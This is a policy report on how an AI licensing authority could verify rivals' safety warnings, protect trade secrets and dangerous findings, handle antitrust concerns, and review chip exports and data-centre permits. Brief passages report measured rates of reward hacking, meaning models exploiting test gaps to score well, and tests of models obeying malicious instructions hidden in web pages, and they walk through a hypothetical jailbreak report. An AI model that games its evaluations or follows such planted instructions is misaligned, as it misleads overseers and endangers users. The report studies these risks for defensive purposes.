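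Ehsan suggests that a developer might refuse because a tester could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. It might also refuse because the tests would produce written warnings, and a company that released a model despite one could face heavy damages if something went wrong. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, called the potential liability "enormous". If only one developer lets rivals test its models, only that developer builds up a record of known risks. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably has to be compulsory, but warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other and keeping smaller ones out.

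Musk went further than the proposed contract and suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Tests at that stage would be much more useful for deciding whether to grant a deployment licence, but they would show competitors what a developer is about to sell.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that meet to discuss safety can end up discussing how fast to compete. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from antitrust law. Under the White House Accord, signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this may allow them to cooperate without antitrust concerns. A lawsuit already accuses four of the signatories of agreeing to slow the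 improvement of their products. A legal duty to send warnings to the authority would reduce the need for such meetings, since the authority could pass each warning to the companies concerned.

Other plans rely less on rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, which competitors almost never get. Later that month ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in promising some independent testing and early warnings of danger, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly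 plan a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body could run the same tests on every member, but its largest members would have a say in which flaws it looked for.

The best recent example of comparative testing is the work of Gray Swan, a start-up that tests many developers' models for the same faults. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in a test without doing the task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models did best in a separate test of whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page.

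A rival could make Google look careless or careful by truthfully citing only one of the results. Officials who saw both would know that the answer depends on the fault and the model. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, which makes its own models.

### Five procedures compared

An authority can make rivals' information more reliable in several ways, which address different problems. It can give the developer notice, require early reports, repeat the tests, test the reporter's own model and punish lies.

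| Procedure | Exaggerated reports | Silence about shared flaws | Findings saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer first | Lets the developer correct mistakes | No effect | No effect |
| Duty to report early | No effect | Helps, if officials can prove what a company knew | Helps most |
| Neutral replication | Helps most | No effect | No effect |
| Testing the reporter's own model | Supplies the missing comparison | Could make it worse | No effect |
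| Penalties for knowing falsehood | Deter lies but not mistakes | Help only if they cover concealment | Help only if the reporter must swear to the date |

Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before anyone else, and often allow 90 days for a repair before they publish. An AI developer should likewise hear early about a flaw that a rival finds in its model, because the developer can usually fix it fastest. But if the rival tells only the developer, the licensing authority may grant a licence without knowing about the flaw. The developer could also block the exact prompts in the rival's report and leave the underlying weakness in place. The rival should therefore send its report to the developer and the authority on the same day. The authority should keep access to the version of the model that the rival tested, and try reworded prompts on the repaired version.

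A duty to report would have to apply all year, because otherwise a rival could save its findings for a licence review. The law might require a company to report a serious failure within seven days of reproducing it. Developers might respond by no longer testing their competitors' models, so that they have nothing to report. The duty should therefore also cover serious jailbreaks that a company finds in its own model, which licensing rules would require it to test anyway. The authority could then check whether other models have the same weakness.

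Staff should start replication with the version the applicant wants to release, with its safeguards on, because results from a stripped-down version may not apply to the public product. The rival should supply its full logs, including failed attempts. Staff should first repeat the rival's test exactly, then repeat it with their own software and prompts, which would reveal faults like those in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. In a thirty-day review, staff would have about fifteen days for this work.

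This procedure will not settle some reports. If a rival claims that a model behaves badly only in rare circumstances during long tasks, two weeks of testing may find nothing even if the claim is true. Officials should record such a report as unresolved, not false, and could ask an independent evaluator with access to the developer's training records to look further. But that evaluator's staff may be unable to test other companies' models for comparison. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, because the companies fear leaks to rivals.

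Testing the reporting company's own models lets officials check its sworn statement on whether they share the flaw. It also discourages the company from demanding a restriction that it would have to accept itself. But if officials test only the companies that file reports, they penalize companies for reporting flaws that their own models share. The authority should instead run every confirmed attack against all comparable models, whoever reported it, so that a company that stays silent is protected only until somebody else reports the flaw. The authority could also give the first company to report a shared flaw extra time to repair its own model, much as competition authorities spare the first cartel member to confess.

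Officials should be most cautious with penalties. Suppose a fine halves the number of false reports in the earlier illustration, from 380 to 190, without affecting the true ones. The chance that a report is right would rise from 17% to about 30%. If the fine also deterred half of the honest reporters, the chance would fall back to 17%, and officials would hear about 40 of the 100 flawed models instead of 80. This is a further reason to fine only knowingly false reports and concealment. A failed replication does not prove that a reporter lied or concealed anything, because in the illustration staff fail to confirm one real flaw in ten.

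## Handling trade secrets and dangerous information

When a rival reports a jailbreak of a developer's model, officials need the exact prompts to check the report, and the developer needs them to answer it. Anyone else who reads the prompts might use them. The authority therefore has to decide who may see each piece of evidence, and that decision should depend on why the evidence is secret.

### Four reasons for secrecy

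The table uses the licensing file of Norvane, the imaginary developer.

| Reason for secrecy | Example | Who could misuse it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | How Norvane trained its safeguards | Competitors | Outside lawyers and experts may read it, but competitors' staff may not |
| Security of the model | Where Norvane stores the weights and who can reach them | Thieves and spies | Only vetted people may read it, in a secure place |
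| Danger if a method spreads | A jailbreak that works | Anyone | As few people as possible may read it until developers have repaired the flaw |
| State classification | The model's score on a secret government test | Foreign governments | Only people with a government clearance may read it, and everyone else gets a summary |

Putting trade secrets and dangerous information in a single "confidential" category would leave some of this information poorly protected. A rival's engineer could pass any background check and still copy Norvane's training method. An outside lawyer has no use for a jailbreak but could lose a laptop containing one. Norvane may disclose its own trade secrets, but it should not be able to authorise publication of a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models.

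The reasons for secrecy also expire at different times. A plan for a new feature stops being secret when the feature goes on sale, while a description of how Norvane guards its weights stays sensitive as long as the company uses the same defences.

Both companies and officials may use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. Norvane might call a failed safety test a trade secret, and an agency might classify its own mistake. De Mooy would classify only technical findings and make officials notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to publish a required report.

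### Redaction, protective orders and closed hearings

Redaction is the simplest tool. The applicant files a complete version for officials and a public version with the secrets removed. It labels each deletion with one of the four reasons and explains in a sworn statement what harm publication would do. Officials then restore any text that the stated reason doesn't justify removing. For example, they should restore a safeguard's failure rate even if the applicant considers it commercially damaging, because it is a safety result. If the deletions make a passage meaningless, the applicant writes a public summary and officials check it against the original.

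An objector who needs more than the public version can ask for a protective order. The order names the people who may read the evidence, limits what they may use it for and sets penalties for disclosure. For commercial secrets, it usually gives access only to outside lawyers and experts. But the lawyers then can't show the evidence to their own client, who may be the only person able to spot an error in it.

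Even this limited access can be challenged in court. When the Federal Communications Commission reviewed two large cable and satellite mergers, it decided to let outside lawyers and experts for other companies read confidential contracts with television programmers. CBS and other programmers sued, and in 2015 the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision because the Commission had not adequately explained why these readers needed the contracts. An AI authority should expect to justify access for each type of document.

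A closed hearing lets people argue about secret evidence. The authority first hears everything it can in public. It then excludes anyone the protective order doesn't cover, hears the rest, and publishes an edited transcript. Its written decision should state which conclusions depend on the closed part.

### How the nuclear regulator gives objectors access

People who want to object to a nuclear licence must identify a fault in the application to request a hearing, so they may need to see secret documents first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025) sets out how they could get those documents in one case that predates the 2026 hearing reforms.

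Urenco USA, which runs a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico, wanted to raise the enrichment limit for its recycling and support systems from 5.5% to just under 10% uranium-235. The public could read the environmental information and the proposed edits to the safety analysis report. The NRC withheld three other documents, including the description of the proposed changes and a summary of the plant's safety analysis, which an objector would probably want most.

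The NRC divides secret but unclassified information into two types. Sensitive information includes commercial secrets and security-related details, according to an earlier NRC notice. Safeguards information is more tightly controlled and mainly concerns the protection of nuclear sites and materials from theft and sabotage. The procedure had six steps:

1. **Request.** Within 10 days of the notice, the objector wrote to the NRC describing its interest in the case. To get sensitive information, it had to explain why the public version was not enough. To get safeguards information, it had to show that each reader needed it for a specific contention and that someone on its side had the skill to use it.
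2. **Decision on need.** NRC staff had 10 days to decide whether the objector was likely to have standing and really needed the documents.
3. **Challenge.** An objector refused on these grounds had five days to ask a judge to reverse the decision. Another party had five days to oppose the release of sensitive information that would harm its interests outside the case.
4. **Background check.** Readers of safeguards information gave fingerprints and paid $369 each, unless they were exempt. They could see and correct the records behind a proposed refusal.
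5. **Access.** Readers could have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or obey a protective order. They could read safeguards information at an approved site if they had no secure storage of their own.
6. **Contention.** The objector normally had 25 days after getting access to file any contention based on the documents.

An AI authority should copy the practice of assessing a person's need for a document separately from their trustworthiness, since a person can meet one test and fail the other. The appeal to a judge is also worth copying, because staff could otherwise weaken an objection they dislike by refusing access.

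The procedure gives objectors 10 days to explain why they need documents they haven't read. Like the contention test, this is harder on objectors with little money. The procedure also has no special rule for competitors, though a judge could write one into a protective order.

The timetable is too long for a thirty-day AI review. Staff had until day 40 to prepare sensitive documents and a draft non-disclosure agreement, and until day 190 for safeguards information. If they used all of that time and a judge approved access the same day, a ruling on the resulting contentions would come after day 100 for sensitive documents and after day 250 for safeguards information.

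Most of the delay comes from work that an AI authority could do in advance. It could maintain a secure reading room, vet a pool of lawyers and technical experts each year, and have them sign a standing agreement. When an application arrived, staff would only have to decide which members of the pool needed which documents. They could do that in a day, and a judge could be available to hear challenges the next day.

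### What a special advocate can and cannot do

State classification causes the hardest problem, because the company or person facing a restriction may never see the evidence for it. The UK uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent someone a court has excluded from a closed hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 it extended closed hearings to civil cases more generally.

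The advocate can talk freely with the excluded person before reading the secret evidence. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that person, and the government can object. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges the evidence, but usually cannot ask the excluded person, who might know whether it is true.

Suppose officials have intelligence, including logs, that criminals used Norvane's model to break into a hospital. Norvane's engineers might see immediately that the logs came from a different company's model. A lawyer might miss this and couldn't show the engineers the logs. In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the British government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

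British judges have tried to limit the unfairness by requiring a minimum of disclosure. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a company, Iran's Bank Mellat, which the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial markets over alleged links to the country's nuclear programme. But in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance.

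When Bank Mellat's case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the judges held a closed session to consider a secret judgment and found nothing in it that affected their reasoning. They ruled for the bank, partly because the Treasury had acted without first giving it a chance to respond.

An AI licensing law should guarantee a similar minimum, since the courts might not. The authority should always tell the developer which version of its model is at issue, what the model allegedly did and which safeguard failed. Anthropic says officials told it less than that in June 2026. The authority should also clear at least one of the developer's engineers to see the evidence, and give the special advocate an independent technical expert. If it excludes an objector from a closed hearing, the objector needs a special advocate too.

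### Keeping a competitor's secrets from rivals

A rival's employee can keep a promise of secrecy and still benefit from reading Norvane's file. If she learns that Norvane tried three ways of training a safeguard and that two failed, she will not spend months trying those two. Nobody could prove that she had used the information, and she might not realise that she had.

US courts ask whether a lawyer takes part in a client's competitive decisions, such as pricing or product design, before letting the lawyer see an opponent's secrets. In patent cases, they may also bar a lawyer who has read those secrets from helping to obtain patents in the same field for a set time.

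An AI authority could impose a similar cooling-off period on outside experts. Someone who reads about Norvane's safeguards might agree not to build competing ones for a year. The ban should last about as long as the information remains valuable, so a planned release date justifies a much shorter ban than a training method. But few people understand frontier models well, and many of them would refuse work that kept them out of the industry for a year. The authority would probably have to pay experts to accept the restriction or do without some of the best ones.

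Neutral experts are usually a better choice than experts hired by a rival. The authority would select them, pay them from a fee charged to all applicants and exclude anyone now working for either company. They could read both sides' evidence and report whether the rival's claim was correct without showing the rival Norvane's file. They should still disclose past employers and accept a short cooling-off period before working for a developer.

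One-way submission would be enough for most warnings from rivals. The rival would send its evidence, get a receipt, and later read the public decision, but it would never see Norvane's file or reply. Because the rival couldn't correct a misleading reply, staff may need to ask it carefully worded questions. For example, they could ask it to list every setting it tested. Asking specifically whether the attack works when a second classifier screens the answers would reveal that Norvane uses one.

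### Whether antitrust law prevents safety exchanges

One-way submission also avoids most antitrust problems, because a company that reports a danger to the government makes no agreement with a competitor. The risk is greater when competitors exchange information directly, and the US has little official guidance on how to do so lawfully.

The Justice Department and the FTC have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to DLA Piper (2026), they had earlier withdrawn healthcare statements that described some information exchanges they would not challenge. The Justice Department invited comments on new guidance until 21 May (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). No guidance specific to AI safety appears to have followed.

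The closest existing guidance is a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity by antitrust agencies. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies thought that sharing technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the exchange was properly designed. Sharing jailbreaks, incident reports and defensive techniques between AI developers is similar to sharing that kind of information. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is riskier, because companies should compete on those decisions. One developer can safely tell another that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, but it should not offer to delay a release if the other will too. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers agreements of this second kind.

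Developers disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI had been working on safety with the other two companies for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But in April the three companies were unsure what they could lawfully share about attempts to copy their models, according to comments by the International Center for Law & Economics, which cite Bloomberg.

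Officials have offered to talk. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official then in charge of antitrust, said in September that the government was considering an update to the 2014 statement and that no frontier developer had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information on loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract information from US companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured an exemption in the annual defence bill, but its current status is unclear.

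An antitrust exemption seems unnecessary for reports to a licensing authority. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Frontier Model Forum could request a letter covering exchanges of jailbreaks. The letter would reassure its members but would not stop private lawsuits.

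The authority should also be careful about what information it passes between companies. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department recently filed statements in two cases about competitors' use of an outside benchmarking service, so using an intermediary does not remove the antitrust risk. The authority can safely tell a developer that a jailbreak works on its model, but it should leave out anything that reveals a competitor's plans.

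### One jailbreak report from submission to publication

Suppose a rival finds a jailbreak that lets users direct Norvane's model at the water control system. The rival reports the jailbreak on day 8 of a thirty-day review, sending the exact prompts and complete logs to both the authority and Norvane.

The rival sends two other items only to the authority. One is the software it used to find the jailbreak, which is a trade secret. The other is the results of trying the jailbreak on its own models, which could show Norvane how to attack them.

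| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's testers | Everything the rival sent | Day 8 |
| Norvane's safety staff | The prompts, logs, model version, settings and alleged harm | Day 8 |
| Other developers whose models fail the same test | The prompts and the result for their own model | Once testers confirm it |
| The control system's manufacturer | The flaws in its software, but not the jailbreak | Once testers confirm them |
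| Water companies | The severity and how to protect themselves | Once testers confirm the danger |
| Other objectors | The severity only, unless a vetted expert needs the method for their objection | Once testers confirm it |
| The public | The severity, then a general description of the method | In stages |

To answer a claim that its model failed badly, Norvane needs the prompts so it can check whether the rival tested the right version, whether older models give the same answers and whether a fix works. It also needs to know which licensing standard the failure would breach. It then has until day 15 to reply. If the method came from classified intelligence instead, Norvane would get the minimum disclosure described above, and its cleared engineer and special advocate would see the rest.

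The severity statement should cover the possible harm, how often the attack works, how much skill it takes and whether a fix exists. It should leave out the language and the trick used, because either could help an attacker find the method.

Warning the control system's manufacturer is urgent whether or not Norvane gets a licence, because someone could find the same flaws without Norvane's model. One possible channel for the warning is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026 to coordinate work on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

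When the public should hear depends on who is already in danger. If only the unreleased model has the flaw, the authority can wait until it announces its decision on day 30. If a model on sale has it too, the authority should promptly warn users that the flaw exists and tell them how to protect themselves. The published decision might include this passage:

> A competitor reported a way past the model's safeguards that could help an attacker find flaws in a water control system. The method requires little technical skill, and our testers reproduced it in 9 of 100 attempts. Norvane has since blocked it, and it failed in 500 further attempts on the version we are licensing. We are withholding the details because other products may be vulnerable.

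Once the affected developers have repaired their models, the authority should publicly describe the method in general terms. It could set a limit of 90 days from the report and publicly explain any extension. The exact prompts should stay with vetted researchers for longer, because an attacker might get past the repair by rewording them. Where people have downloaded a vulnerable model, no repair will reach every copy, so the authority may have to withhold the prompts indefinitely. But if someone else publishes the method first, the authority should immediately confirm that it works and publish whatever helps people defend themselves.

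## Who is heard on chip exports and data centres

Redacted files and protective orders help only outsiders who know that a case exists. In US chip export licensing they usually don't know, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, does not normally announce applications or decisions. A company that wants to build a data centre for the same chips may have to defend its plan at a public meeting, but the neighbours can't make it say which models it will train there.

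### A chip licence from application to decision

Imagine that Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 of its H200 processors to a Chinese internet company. A 1995 executive order and Commerce's regulations set out the review:

1. **Application.** Nvidia tells BIS who will buy and use the chips, how many it will ship and what they are for. BIS has nine days to decide the case, return the application or refer it to other departments.
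2. **Agency review.** The Defense, State and Energy departments have 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or refusal. BIS treats silence as having no objection.
3. **Operating Committee.** If the departments disagree, their officials meet in this committee. Its chair, who comes from Commerce, hears the others and usually decides alone.
4. **Escalation.** A department that objects has five days to take the case to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote. After that it can go to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.
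5. **Decision.** BIS issues the licence, often with conditions, or tells Nvidia why it intends to refuse. Nvidia then has 20 days to respond.

The five-step licensing process should take no more than 90 days, but the count stops during tasks such as officials' checks on a buyer abroad. Nvidia said its H200 review lasted more than half a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Outsiders have no right to take part in any of the steps.

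Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse to license H200 sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users
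- its shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to US users
- the recipient will screen its own customers, so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely
- an independent US laboratory will test each shipment, or a sample of it, before export.

The laboratory that tests the chips is the only third party with a formal role. It must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, but it checks only whether the chips perform as the exporter described.

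The rule took effect the day it was published, without public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual comment requirement. Outsiders therefore had no formal say in the general standard or the individual licences. BIS could have asked for comments on the 50% limit without revealing any company's customers.

### What outsiders know about buyers

The 2018 act makes information in licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congress can still obtain this information. In December 2025, Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used the act to demand details of planned chip sales, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks (2025). A committee can publish what it receives if it finds that withholding it would be against the national interest.

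The House Foreign Affairs Committee did this on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies had asked to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce had approved about 879,000. The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all marked as not shipped, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

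Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called fake. Freedom Bunker writes that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses in November. The offices may have been occupied when Nvidia applied, and Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through either company. But if BIS had published the addresses, anyone nearby could have checked them in an afternoon.

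Three kinds of outsider could help officials judge a buyer:

- **A rival chip buyer** knows whether its own orders are late, and may hear who is offering restricted chips for resale.
- **A researcher** can compare company registers, procurement notices and scientific papers that mention the hardware used.
- **A human rights group** may have evidence that a buyer supplies surveillance systems to the police. BIS has considered human rights in most licence reviews since 2020.

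All three can send tips to BIS or to the other departments. But they have to guess which buyers matter, and they won't learn whether a tip affected a decision.

Exporters have much better access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers influenced the investigation. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

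Officials object that published licence figures can mislead. In 2021 the same House committee released data on six months of licence approvals for suppliers to two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Commerce called the data an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising licensing, according to Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The department pointed out that exporters use only about half of all licences. Most of the approvals in the release were for goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on a blacklist.

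Regular publication would answer this objection better than secrecy does. A 2025 law requires annual reports to Congress on licences involving certain blacklisted buyers, including each buyer's name and the decision. But Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025) notes that only the totals can be made public. BIS could instead publish each approved chip buyer's name and address, and the number of chips, 30 days before the first shipment. The exporter's competitors would learn who its customers are, but not what they pay. Smugglers might set up new companies in response, though each would need a new licence.

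### Limits on court review

Section 4821(a), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies act. The exemption covers public comment on rules, formal hearings and the chapter on court review. A court therefore can't overturn a chip licence just because BIS ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons, which are common grounds for overturning other agencies' decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002) records a similar exemption that Congress made in 1979.

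A challenger can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit heard two claims that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers. FedEx objected that Commerce penalised carriers for illegal shipments they didn't know about, and lost. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, objected to being blacklisted over alleged forced labour, and the court found it unlikely to succeed. Both companies were challenging restrictions on themselves. A rights group opposing somebody else's licence would also have to prove standing.

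Commerce's own appeal procedure is no easier for outsiders to use. Its regulations let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action appeal to the under secretary within 45 days of the notice. An American buyer whose order was delayed by an export might qualify, but BIS would not have sent the buyer a notice.

British courts have reviewed export licences more fully. In June 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade won a challenge to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, when the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether past air strikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The government then made the assessment and resumed licensing in July 2020, and a second challenge failed in 2023. The courts heard secret material in closed session, so secrecy alone doesn't prevent court review.

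### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have given US buyers a formal advantage over their foreign rivals. Chipmakers would have had to offer advanced AI chips to US buyers, and fill their outstanding orders, before exporting any to China and certain other countries. The Senate passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Banks’ Secures Key Legislation in Senate-Passed National Defense Authorization Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

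Banks, the bill's sponsor, argued that American companies should not have to wait while chipmakers supplied a strategic competitor. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon did so privately. Both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, so they stood to gain from getting priority. Nvidia replied that it did not deprive American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide.

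Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" a year earlier. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the bill's details.

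The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) claims that the H200 rule includes the bill's core principles, and the rule's certification about US orders clearly resembles the bill's approach. But under the rule, the exporter certifies that no US customer is waiting for an order. BIS says it will routinely check such statements by any method it finds appropriate. The obvious method is to ask the customers. BIS could invite all US buyers to report late orders, which would not reveal the export.

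A strict right of first refusal would be easy to abuse. A cloud company could delay a foreign competitor's delivery by ordering chips it did not urgently need. This could be cheaper than filing a weak objection in a licensing case, because the company would end up with valuable chips. Counting only binding orders with a deposit would make the tactic more expensive, but the largest cloud companies could still afford it.

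### Congressional review and the December defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill, would let Congress block individual chip licences. His committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). By then it also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026).

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) sets out a later version. BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed conditions and its analysis at least 30 days before approving a covered licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer would not support a hostile military and that US buyers would not go short of chips. The director of national intelligence could add a dissenting assessment. Congress could then stop the sale by passing a joint resolution.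 The review period would rise to 60 days for cases sent between 10 July and 7 September.

Supporters wanted a check on an administration that was loosening controls, and compared the review with Congress's existing review of large foreign arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports the opposing arguments. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, wrote that the bill took control from Trump and could let a Democratic House approve sales to China. Sacks endorsed a post making the first argument. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying material.

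Loomer's second point is wrong under Mast's text, which would let Congress block a licence but not grant one. The blocking power is also weak, because a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution.

The notice is the more useful part of the proposal. Committee staff would have 30 days to examine a buyer, and could ask researchers what they knew about it. They would have to ask carefully, because most of the application would stay confidential. A joint resolution could name only the buyer and the type, performance and quantity of chips, but that is still more than the public usually learns. Mast's text also required BIS to seek public input on one general standard, which American companies would have to meet to ship chips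 to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence.

Chipmakers and their critics also disagree about whether sales to China help or harm the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* summarises both positions. One side says that sales keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, while controls encourage China to make its own chips. The other says that sales fill gaps in what China can produce. No single application can settle this dispute, so it belongs in the debate over the general rules.

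In July the Senate's defence bill gained a version of AI OVERWATCH that would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months and require certification to Congress before less advanced ones could be licensed. The House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

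Support for the provisions grew in November. Eastland reports that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put AI OVERWATCH and two related bills in the final defence package. One of the related bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor the buyer's stock. Nvidia and others in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before the hearing Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use its own tracking software.

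As of 4 December, the final text had not been published and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that made the ban permanent. Neither account makes clear whether Congress would keep the power to block individual licences.

### Data-centre permits and the 2026 ballot measures

A US data-centre developer usually needs local land-use approval. The local government typically notifies nearby owners and holds a public hearing before it votes, and neighbours can often challenge the result in court. State or local regulators may also take comments on permits for backup generators and gas turbines. The details vary by state, and a project on land already zoned for industry may not need a hearing.

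In August 2025 the data-centre company Applied Digital announced a 280-megawatt campus in Harwood, a small city in North Dakota. On 3 November 2026 residents voted on an amendment that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, such as 100-megawatt data centres. They rejected it, as Engadget reports in *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The city can therefore still approve such a project without a hearing unless another rule requires one. Some residents may have opposed the new procedure without wanting more data centres, although several accounts call the result a victory for the industry.

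Harwood was the exception among the local measures decided that day. Voters in ten states considered 41 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals differ between trackers. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 4 November Ballotpedia had counted 47 results for the whole year, 46 of them for greater limits.

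Ballot measures on data centres ranged from procedural rules to outright bans. In Ohio, 76% of voters in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard supported bans. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Other measures applied only to sites above a set power demand, often 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for as little as 180 days. Some required officials to get voters' consent to a project. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so neighbours who act late may have little effect on them.

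Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that residents started more than half of the measures. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, spending helped companies much less here than it appears to in federal rulemaking. Voters don't need an engineer's help to answer yes or no. But a ballot is a crude way to decide on a particular project, because voters can't ask the developer for quieter fans and then approve the plan.

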